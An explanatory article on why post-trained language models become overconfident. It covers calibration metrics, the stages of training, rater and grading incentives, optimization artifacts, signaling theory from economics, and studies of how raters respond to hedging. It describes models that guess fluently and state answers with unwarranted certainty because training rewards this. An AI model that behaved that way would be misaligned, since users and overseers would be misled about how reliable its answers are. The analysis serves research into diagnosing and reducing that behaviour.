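# Rater Incentives and Optimization Dynamics as Causes of Overconfident Language Models

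## What overconfidence means and where in training it could arise

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text (tokens) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers train modern language models in two phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and answer questions in ways people find useful. A model is overconfident when its confidence, on a specified measure, exceeds its accuracy on average. Since 2022, several research groups have found that post-training pushes models toward overconfidence.

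Overconfidence does harm when a model makes errors without warning the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of legal research, where models have cited nonexistent court decisions with no sign of doubt. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some point to an incentive created by raters, who often cannot check answers and may reward the ones that sound sure. Others suspect the training method itself, which might concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs regardless of what raters prefer. Better-equipped raters would help if the first explanation is right, but would do little if the second is.

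### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* come true. To turn this into one number, researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

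$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number of answers overall.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, all the answers fall in one bin and the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. A model with the same 60 right answers and a confidence of 0.60 on each has an ECE of zero. If the confidences vary but average 0.95, the ECE can be higher than 0.35 but not lower, because opposite gaps in different bins cannot cancel.

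ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. Showing overconfidence requires the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is +0.35 for the first model here. A perfect ECE also doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. The second model's scores don't help its user tell which 60 answers to trust. Papers also compute ECE differently, so their values may not be comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that averages squared gaps.

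The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative in *q* is $2(q-p)$, so the expected score is lowest, which is best, at $q = p$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

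AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table adds a third model to the two above.

| Model (60 of 100 right) | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
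|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.95 on every answer | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.363 | 0.5 |
| B: 0.60 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| C: 0.99 on right answers, 0.89 on wrong ones | +0.35 | 0.362 | 0.317 | 1.0 |

Model C is as overconfident as model A, but it ranks its answers perfectly, so a user who had learned to discard every answer below 0.9 could use it safely. Its answers at 0.89 confidence are always wrong, which would mislead a user who took that number at face value.

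Real models can also rank questions well by how likely they are to answer correctly, yet be poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, its predictions had a better AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864) but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the arithmetic AUROC only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. The model trained only on trivia had therefore already ranked the arithmetic questions nearly correctly, but its probabilities were inaccurate, and on tasks other than trivia they were mostly too low.

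### Four measures of confidence

Every one of these scores needs a confidence for each answer, and there are at least four places to get it.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ it is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and researchers often take the $T$-th root so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long. It works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In free text it divides one answer among its possible wordings. Sampling confidence avoids that problem: the experimenter draws many answers to the same question and counts the share that agree in meaning. Stated confidence is a number or grade of certainty, such as "80%" or "highly likely", that the model writes when asked. Hedging is unprompted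 wording that marks doubt, such as "I think" or "perhaps", and it is often the only signal an ordinary reader gets.

These four measures of confidence can differ for the same model. Suppose a model is asked for the first US president and assigns probability 0.5 to the reply "George Washington", 0.4 to "Washington" and 0.1 to "John Adams". Its token confidence in its most likely reply is 0.5, but its sampling confidence over many draws is about 0.9, because the first two replies give the same answer. It might write 99% when asked how sure it is, and its ordinary reply might contain no hedge. If the same pattern holds across a set of questions and the model gets 85% of them right, it is underconfident in its tokens, slightly overconfident in its samples and clearly overconfident in its statements.

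Tian and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in 2023 assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model toward responses that people prefer. They used questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The paper compares stated confidence with the models' "conditional probabilities". Because many companies did not expose token probabilities, the team estimated these by drawing ten answers per question and taking the share that matched the most common one, which is called sampling confidence above. The table gives the ECE of stated and sampling confidence when the model had to supply one guess and its probability together; lower is better.

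| Model | TriviaQA: sampling / stated | SciQ: sampling / stated | TruthfulQA: sampling / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

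Stated confidence did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. The prompt made a large difference. When the team asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, its SciQ error fell from 0.201 to 0.056. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for its probability in a second turn, after it had answered, its SciQ error rose to 0.340, worse than sampling. Llama 2's stated numbers were closer to its accuracy but were worse for choosing which trivia answers to keep.

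These are old models and short factual questions, so the ranking of methods may not hold for current systems. Whatever post-training had done to the spread of these models' samples, the models retained some information about whether their answers were correct, and asking them directly could elicit it. The lesson more likely to last is that an explanation of why a model's samples converge on one answer may not explain what the model writes about its own certainty.

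### The 2023 plots and the 2026 figures

The debate grew quickly after OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training. The base model's confidence closely followed its accuracy, but the post-trained model's did not. The plots showed that post-training had damaged calibration, but not which part of post-training caused the damage. Tian and colleagues found the same kind of damage when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, an open model.

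Kadavath and colleagues had seen the problem a year before the GPT-4 report. Their RLHF-trained policy (the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses) looked badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice evaluations, but a single adjustment, raising the temperature to 2.5, largely fixed this on three of them. A temperature *T* above 1 flattens a distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling, so at 2.5 a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes roughly 76% to 24%, with the order unchanged. The researchers remarked that reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions toward whatever earns the most reward, but did not test the idea. It is a natural suspicion, because raters read the written response and never see the probabilities behind it, so their preference for confident wording does not obviously explain why probabilities over the letters A to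 D should sharpen.

Less evidence is available for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. The testing firm Artificial Analysis does measure guessing, using a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September, before a revision of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too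 easy.

This definition divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 36 wrong and declines 4 has a hallucination rate of 90%, though it is wrong on only 36% of the questions. OpenAI evidently used another measure when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that the launch post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day 2%, far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. Guessing is also different from overconfidence. A model that attempted every question and got some wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%, but its stated confidence could still be well calibrated if it honestly wrote "20%" beside its weakest answers.

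Even when read correctly, a gap between 51% and 4% cannot identify a cause. Two companies' models can differ at the same time in pretraining data, size, raters, automatic graders, strength of optimization and whether the model was trained to decline. Comparisons within one company isolate the cause only a little better. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points. So a developer can cut guessing sharply without giving up correct answers, but outsiders cannot tell which change reduced the guessing.

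### Where each suspected cause would enter

Pretraining penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, and large base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The suspected causes of overconfidence act only after pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same penalty but applies it to a smaller set of example answers written by people or other models. This stage uses no reward, so any harm to calibration here cannot come from raters' comparisons or from maximizing a reward. It could come from the examples. If their writers knew the answers and stated them without hedging, a model that lacks the knowledge may still learn the tone. The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models give an answer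 more confidence when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Researchers who measure calibration only before fine-tuning and after RLHF will attribute all of these effects to RLHF.

In reward modeling, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model $r$ to predict their choices. They usually model the probability that raters prefer response 1 as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two responses and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If raters pick the more confident response more often than its accuracy justifies, the reward model will learn to reward confidence too much. It may also develop a bias toward confidence that the raters did not have.

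RLHF then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward favors confident answers, the policy picks up that preference at this stage. Maximization itself and the particular form of the penalty could also cause overconfidence here, whether or not the reward favors it.

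Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and β again controls how closely the model is kept to that reference. The shape of the loss can also have effects separate from the raters' preferences.

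Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters with a program that checks the final answer, typically giving 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" also scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead lost *c* points, guessing would beat abstaining only when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, that is, when *p* exceeds $c/(1+c)$. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so *c* is 1 and a model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Most benchmarks have no such penalty, and Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this gives models, and the labs training them, an incentive to attempt every question. Leaderboards can put this pressure on developers even when training uses no automatic grader.

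This leaves five candidate explanations:

- Raters who cannot check an answer favor the one that sounds sure, and training passes their preference on to the model.
- Graders score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention, so guessing always pays.
- Maximizing a reward piles probability onto the highest-scoring responses, even when the reward takes no account of confidence.
- The KL penalty in its usual form carries over the reference model's leanings, so that the policy can favor the majority's choice more strongly than raters' proportions warrant.
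- Post-training stops scoring the model's probabilities as predictions, so nothing holds them to the frequency of being right.

The raters' preference for sure-sounding answers is a *rater incentive*, an extra reward for sounding sure that comes from the judgments of people or of models standing in for them. When graders give errors and abstentions the same score, they create a *grading incentive*, a pressure to guess that comes from the scoring rule. Maximization, the KL penalty and the end of predictive scoring would all produce an *optimization artifact*, a change in confidence that comes from the form of the objective or from the training algorithm and would occur even if the reward neither favored nor penalized confidence.

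When a rater marks down "I don't know" as unhelpful, this counts as a rater incentive, because rewriting the automatic grader's rules would not change the rater's judgment. The usual RLVR reward gives "42" and "I think it's 42" the same score, so it is neutral about wording, but it still rewards guessing more than abstaining on average. To isolate optimization artifacts with a neutral reward, an experimenter has to remove the option to abstain or score abstention separately.

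The causes can also work together. Raters might have only a slight preference for assured wording, and a strong optimizer might turn it into near-certainty. Both would then be necessary, because the optimizer would have nothing to amplify if raters were indifferent, and a gentler optimizer would leave the preference slight. Researchers who vary only one of the two could attribute the whole effect to it.

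## The signaling argument: why raters who cannot check answers may reward confidence

People who need a doctor, a mechanic or a financial analyst can rarely observe skill directly, so they judge it partly by how sure the person sounds. According to the signaling argument, the same thing happens when language models are trained. Raters who cannot tell whether an answer is right take confidence as a sign that it is, and so prefer confident answers.

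For decades, economists have studied advisers who want to look well informed. Their results only partly support the signaling argument, because advisers in these theories exaggerate under some conditions and say what the audience already expects under others.

### When advisers exaggerate and when they play safe

Many of these theories are games of "cheap talk", in which an adviser's message matters only through what the listener concludes from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, consider an adviser with private evidence about some fact. More able advisers have more reliable evidence. The adviser makes a statement, and an evaluator who later learns the truth compares the two to revise his opinion of her ability. She cares only about that opinion. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that, when evidence varies continuously, full honesty is almost never an equilibrium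 (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own).

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) assumes that the prior expectation and the private evidence both follow normal distributions. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, a forecaster's own evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is the average, 3%. An evaluator who expects honesty will infer from this forecast that her evidence was 4%, and will judge her by how far 4% is from the outcome. But she expects the outcome to be near 3%, since evidence so far from expectations is probably part noise. She would look more able if the evaluator thought her evidence was 3%, so she announces 2.5%, the average of 2% and 3%.

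The incentive reverses when the forecaster knows how good she is. Better forecasters rely more on their own evidence, so their forecasts are further from 2%, and a bold forecast becomes a sign of ability. If the evaluator takes reports as honest best estimates, the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Contests also encourage exaggeration, because when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, someone whose bold forecast comes true shares it with fewer rivals. With very many contestants, the forecaster in the example would announce about 3.2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasters whose errors fit this pattern.

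In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) found that managers who want to look like fast learners at first exaggerate their own information, and later become too reluctant to change their investments when new information arrives. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the market in this theory never observes the true state of the world. That makes this market the closer analogue of a rater who cannot check answers.

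These conditions suggest that RLHF should encourage exaggeration, because language models have some information about their own reliability, as Kadavath et al. and Tian et al. showed, and many raters never learn the truth. The contest result applies less well to RLHF, because a contest's judge measures how far each forecast is from the truth.

Playing safe can also produce overconfidence. In the simplest version of the reputational game, the question has two possible answers and the adviser can only name one of them. Suppose the evaluator gives "yes" a 90% chance beforehand, and the adviser's evidence, which is right 80% of the time, points to "no". By Bayes' rule her own probability for "yes" is

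$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69.$$

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, with evidence of this quality, honest reporting is possible only if the prior lies between 20% and 80%. At 90%, the adviser would say "yes" whatever her evidence, so her statement would convey no information. A language model that learned the same habit would state the popular answer flatly even when its own evidence supported only 69% confidence. On questions where raters have no strong expectation, the same pull toward the prior would make the model sound less sure.

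Laboratory evidence supports part of this theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked people to report to evaluators, who judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the state of the world was more uncertain. The experiment also produced two phenomena that standard theory does not predict.

Advisers may also worry about looking biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a decision maker who suspects that his adviser always favors one course of action. An unbiased adviser then loses reputation whenever she recommends that course, even if she turns out to be right. If she cares enough about future influence, she stops recommending it, and her advice carries no information. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) identifies circumstances in which the same concern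 leads unbiased experts to take the suspect position deliberately.

Morris's logic extends to confidence, though neither paper is about it. A model would have a reason to hedge if raters suspected it of bluffing, and a reason to sound sure if they suspected it of evasion.

In the theory closest to RLHF, Hörner and Onuchic's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a person chooses between two chatbots, only one of which has access to the answer. Each chatbot earns a reward only if the person picks it. The person knows enough to rule out answers far from the truth. In the equilibrium that is best for her, the informed chatbot tells the truth. The other makes up answers that follow the same distribution as the true ones, so she cannot identify it by the kind of answers it gives.

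This outcome requires the person to favor the less expected answer when both look plausible. If she chose at random instead, the uninformed chatbot would do better by giving safe answers that she already finds believable. It is not known whether real raters favor the less expected answer in such cases. The theory also leaves out tone, since neither chatbot can hedge or say that it does not know. It explains why an uninformed system might guess fluently, but does little to explain how sure it will sound.

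### The premises and their weak points

The signaling argument needs five premises:

1. Ability is hidden.
2. Able advisers are surer than others.
3. Raters know this and treat confidence as evidence of ability.
4. Raters seldom check answers.
5. Training follows the ratings.

The economists' advisers have lasting reputations, whereas raters typically compare two anonymous responses, often from the same model. Raters may therefore have no view of the model's ability. The argument does not need them to, because it depends on the chance *p* that this particular answer is right, which varies from question to question and is as hard to observe as ability.

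In the normal forecasting example, abler advisers must be surer, because better evidence leaves a narrower range of likely outcomes. In real life, many people are sure and wrong, and training can break the link between confident wording and accuracy in a language model that initially had it. But even if the premise fails for the model, raters will still bring a habit of trusting confidence to its answers if confidence tracked ability well enough among the people they have dealt with all their lives.

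The most serious objection is that raters would not keep treating confidence as evidence. If every response sounds confident, confidence reveals nothing, and a rational rater should stop rewarding it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that advisers in equilibrium cannot fool a rational listener on average. For any message, the cases where it overstates the adviser's belief balance those where it understates it. In *Professional Advice* (1999), they reached a stark version of this result, in which the expert can credibly convey which way her information points but not how strongly, so listeners would ignore degrees of confidence.

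To discount confidence rationally, however, raters would have to know how often this system's confident-sounding responses turn out wrong, and people who seldom check have no way to find out. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the temptation to misreport can affect real outcomes when the evaluator is not fully rational.

RLHF adds a second obstacle, because the reward model learns from comparisons collected earlier. If confidence was a useful sign of accuracy in those comparisons, the reward model keeps scoring confident answers higher even after the policy has changed and confidence no longer indicates accuracy. New comparisons could correct this, but only if the raters who supply them have noticed the change.

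Raters seldom check answers, but how much they check varies. Developers can hire specialists, give raters search tools and allow more time per comparison, and many raters can catch an obvious error without looking anything up. The worked example below therefore treats the amount of checking as a variable.

Training may not follow the ratings. Developers also write guidelines, filter data and mix in automatic checks, any of which can cancel a preference that raters have. The reward model may also learn the wrong preference, such as rewarding length when raters liked accuracy. A preference for confidence measured among raters is therefore weaker evidence than one measured in the reward used for training. *What raters and reward models prefer in practice* covers both.

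### How training can stand in for strategy

In economic models of advice, the adviser chooses her words because she foresees their effect on the listener, but a language model can end up behaving the same way without that foresight. Hörner and Onuchic make a similar point about their chatbots, which don't aim to mislead anyone and are simply rewarded for being picked.

Suppose that a policy words a given answer in a sure way with probability $q$ and in a hedged way otherwise, and that the sure wording earns Δ more reward on average. Write $q = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is an adjustable number inside the policy and σ is the logistic function from the reward model. The expected reward then changes with $z$ at the rate

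$$q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

A training step that follows this slope makes the sure wording more likely whenever Δ is positive. This doesn't require the model to have beliefs about raters or intend to impress them. Similarly, breeders change a plant by keeping the seeds of the specimens they like.

This kind of selection has limits that a calculating adviser would not face. It needs variation, so if the policy almost never hedges, $q(1-q)$ is close to zero and training changes little, even when hedging would earn more. The policy can also match its tone to its chance of being right only if its internal state tracks that chance. Otherwise, training responds to the average of Δ over all questions and gives every answer the same tone.

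### A worked example

Suppose a model's answer is fixed, but it can be worded confidently or with a hedge. The size of Δ depends on how often raters check answers.

- Sounding sure earns a bonus $b$ at once.
- A rater checks the answer with probability $v$.
- If the rater finds that a sure-sounding answer is wrong, the response loses $c$.
- A hedged answer earns no bonus and loses nothing if it is wrong.

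An answer with probability $p$ of being right is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the sure wording has an expected advantage of

$$\Delta = b - v(1-p)c.$$

Sounding confident is the better strategy when $b > v(1-p)c$. With $b = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and $p = 0.6$, the right-hand side is $0.4v$, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time would do best to sound confident in every answer as long as raters check fewer than a quarter of them.

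The bonus in this example is a reward difference of only 0.1. Under the usual formula for raters' choices, the confident wording then wins about 52.5% of unchecked comparisons against a hedged version of the same answer, a preference so slight that a developer could easily overlook it.

If nobody checks, the condition becomes $b > 0$, and $p$ has dropped out of it. Sounding sure then pays equally for an answer that is almost certainly right and for one that is almost certainly wrong, so a policy that maximizes reward gives both the same tone. A reader who sees a sure answer learns nothing, because

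$$\Pr(p \mid \text{sure}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{sure} \mid p)\,\Pr(p)}{\Pr(\text{sure})} = \frac{1 \cdot \Pr(p)}{1} = \Pr(p).$$

If raters check some answers, confidence again carries information about whether an answer is right. Solving the condition for $p$, confidence increases the expected reward only when $p$ exceeds $1 - b/(vc)$. The table still uses $b = 0.1$ and $c = 1$. It is based on the assumptions that the model gets questions of every difficulty equally often, so that $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the policy has an accurate estimate of how likely each answer is to be right.

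| Share of answers checked | Confidence pays when *p* exceeds | Answers that sound sure | Accuracy of sure answers | Accuracy of hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no cutoff | 100% | 50% | none hedged |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 50% | none hedged |
| 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.6 | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 20% | 90% | 40% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 45% |

Checking has no effect on tone until its rate passes $b/c$, here 10%, at which point a small increase has a large effect. A developer who raised checking from 2% to 8% and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that raters were not causing the overconfidence.

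The calculation assumes that raters check sure and hedged answers equally often, but a confident tone might discourage checking. If raters check 30% of hedged answers but only 20% of sure ones, then at $p = 0.6$ the advantage of sounding sure rises from −0.02 to +0.02.

The example also helps answer the objection that rational raters should ignore confidence. When every answer sounds sure, a rational rater gives no credit for tone. But she has never seen a hedged answer, so she can suppose that any hedged answer must be very weak and penalize it. This penalty has the same effect as a reward for confidence, because the bonus is the difference between the rewards for sure and hedged wording. It also removes the incentive to hedge, so her suspicion is never tested. If some responses hedged for reasons unrelated to their quality, she would have no reason to penalize them, but she could learn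 this only by checking the results.

The timing of the reward matters as much as the amount of checking. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, study an expert who can recommend a safe option or a risky one. A manager carries out a risky recommendation only some of the time, and the expert's reputation changes only if he does, because otherwise nobody sees how it would have turned out. She recommends the risk when its chance of success exceeds

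$$\frac{L}{G + b + L},$$

where $L$ is the reputation she loses by a visible failure, $G$ is what she gains by a visible success, and $b$ is a bonus paid only for success. How often the manager follows her advice drops out, because gains and losses both wait for the outcome.

A developer could apply the same idea to tone by giving the bonus for confidence only when a check confirms the answer. The advantage of sounding sure would become $v[pb - (1-p)c]$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $c/(b+c)$. With the numbers above, the cutoff is 0.91 whether raters check 1% of answers or all of them. Rare checks would still leave a weak training signal, since the expression shrinks with $v$. The harm in the original example comes from rewarding confidence before anyone knows whether it was justified.

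### Inference and taste

Some raters may reward confidence because they infer from it that the answer is probably right. Others may prefer a direct style and find "I think" and "perhaps" tiresome, even when they know the facts. Both count as rater incentives, and the worked example represents both with the same $b$.

Raters may prefer confident answers because they take confidence as a sign of accuracy or because they like directness. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling raters which answers are wrong, then asking them to choose between a confident and a hedged wording of the same wrong answer. Raters who use tone only to guess at accuracy should then have no preference for the confident wording, because they already know the answer is wrong. Raters who like directness should still prefer it, unless they also think a confident error deserves a penalty. Right answers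 make a poorer test, because a rater who knows an answer is right can reasonably see the hedge as a flaw.

The objection that rational raters would learn to discount confidence applies only when raters treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. A taste for confident writing doesn't depend on a belief about accuracy, so seeing confident errors need not change it. This taste also extends to emails, poems and other tasks that have no right answer.

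The two reasons require different remedies. A rater who infers accuracy from tone should change her choices if the developer shows her how often the system's confident answers are wrong. If a rater prefers directness itself, the developer needs to give her instructions about style or correct the reward afterward.

The two kinds of rater may also affect the model differently. Raters who like directness could teach it to drop hedges while leaving its stated probabilities accurate, because "There is a 60% chance that it is Canberra" is already a direct sentence. Raters who infer ability from confidence would tend to push those probabilities up as well.

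### What the argument predicts

If raters are an important cause of overconfidence, several patterns should follow. Some of them depend on raters inferring from a confident tone that an answer is correct, and would not hold if raters simply liked confident answers.

- More checking should reduce overconfidence, perhaps only after the checking rate passes a threshold. The studies in *Experiments on the raters* vary this directly.

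- Raters who know the subject should reward unjustified confidence less, because they catch more errors without looking anything up. In the basic version of the theory by Hörner and Onuchic, answers lie on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge whose own information may be off by as much as 1 picks the informed chatbot two times in three, and one whose information is off by at most 0.2 picks it about 91% of the time. The improvement need not be smooth in every setting. Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, found that a listener relies entirely on his own information when it is of middling quality, however well informed the adviser may be. Raters with middling knowledge might then reward agreement with their own views more than confidence.

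- Higher stakes should reduce overconfidence if they raise the cost of a confident error. In the worked example, raising $c$ from 1 to 5 lowers the checking rate at which confidence stops paying from 25% to 5%. Lukyanov and Vlasova likewise find that experts with high reputations demand stronger evidence before recommending a risk, provided that a visible failure hurts them enough more than it hurts others. The stakes have to reach the ratings, though. A rater paid by the hour loses nothing if a patient later follows bad medical advice, so dangerous topics will not produce careful answers by themselves.

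- Overconfidence should be worse on answers that raters already believe. This follows from the theories in which advisers play safe, and it would show up as flat statements of popular misconceptions alongside hedged statements of surprising truths. Hörner and Onuchic add that an uninformed system with a strong initial reputation should stick more closely to safe answers than one with a weak reputation.

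- Hedging should change before token confidence does, because raters judge only the words. When two responses give the same answer and differ only in tone, a preference between them acts directly on phrases such as "I think" and gives no direct reason to move probability from one answer to another. Stated confidence should also change early if raters see the numbers, or if training on tone carries over to them. Token confidence in the answer itself could rise later as a side effect, since a policy that learns to avoid doubtful wording may also learn to avoid the alternatives that went with it. If token probabilities sharpened early in training while hedges and stated numbers stayed the same, the signaling argument would be a poor explanation of the change.

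## What raters and reward models prefer in practice

If raters reward answers that sound sure, their recorded choices should show it. But the reward model trained on those choices may reward confidence more than the raters did, or reward forms of it they never saw. Reward-model generalization, the way a reward model extends raters' choices to new responses, is therefore a possible separate cause of overconfidence. Better-informed raters might not correct this error, because it arises after they make their choices. The error is also separate from the policy's optimizer, because it is in the reward before optimization starts.

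### A slight dislike of doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, examined each stage from raters to finished assistants, using models from 2023. It searched four datasets of compared responses for hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". Raters seem to have disliked expressions of doubt without rewarding emphasis. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases in 2.95% and 2.72%. In direct comparisons of pairs, plain text won 9% more often than emphatic text, while hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

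The lack of a reward for emphasis barely weakens the signaling argument, because plain statements already sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on answers with emphatic openings 89% of the time, plain openings 86% of the time and hedged openings about 10% of the time. A rater who judged accuracy by tone in the same way would score hedged answers lower than plain ones, but emphatic answers hardly any higher.

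A 9% preference is small but could still matter. Under the usual formula for raters' choices, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.09, close to the bonus of 0.1 in the previous section's worked example. That bonus was enough for a confident tone to raise the expected reward on every answer if raters checked few of them.

It is less certain that the hedges themselves caused the losses. Writers hedge when they are unsure, so hedged texts may have lost because they were wrong. The pairwise figures are also inconsistent. If each kind of wording had a fixed effect on raters, the gaps between plain and emphatic text and between emphatic and hedged text should add up to a gap of about 17% between plain and hedged text, twice the one observed. Noise or other differences between the texts must have affected the figures. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the recorded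 choices may not have been made by humans.

### Assistants before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues also asked nine assistants 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. With the standard prompt, the assistants almost always answered in plain statements. Prompts that asked for reasoning or an expression of certainty produced emphatic phrases in 20% of responses and hedges in 14%. Six of the nine assistants used significantly more emphasis than hedging. Only 53% of the emphatic answers were correct.

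The hedged answers were right 32% of the time, less often than the emphatic ones, so tone still helped predict accuracy. A rater who couldn't tell which answer was right would still do better by choosing the emphatic one. This weakens the objection that rational raters would stop trusting confidence once a model became overconfident.

To find where the imbalance began, the team compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The models without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the models with RLHF did the reverse. The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because it includes a model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, while Llama 2's chat models had gone through both. But OpenAI may have changed other things between its three releases.

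RLHF increased emphasis even though raters preferred plain text, and the prompts help explain why. If training teaches a model to rank plain wording first, emphatic wording second and hedged wording last, it will answer plainly when the prompt doesn't ask how certain it is. When a prompt does require the model to express its certainty, it can't use plain wording, so it will choose emphatic wording over hedging.

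A sharper distribution could have produced the reversal without any preference for emphasis. If a model had only one hedge and one emphatic phrase, sharpening would strengthen the base model's leaning toward the hedge. But the team catalogued 105 hedges and 76 emphatic expressions, and sharpening favors the likeliest individual phrases. Suppose a base model gives six hedges a probability of 10% each and two emphatic phrases 20% each. Hedges are more common at first, by 60% to 40%, but enough sharpening would make emphasis more common.

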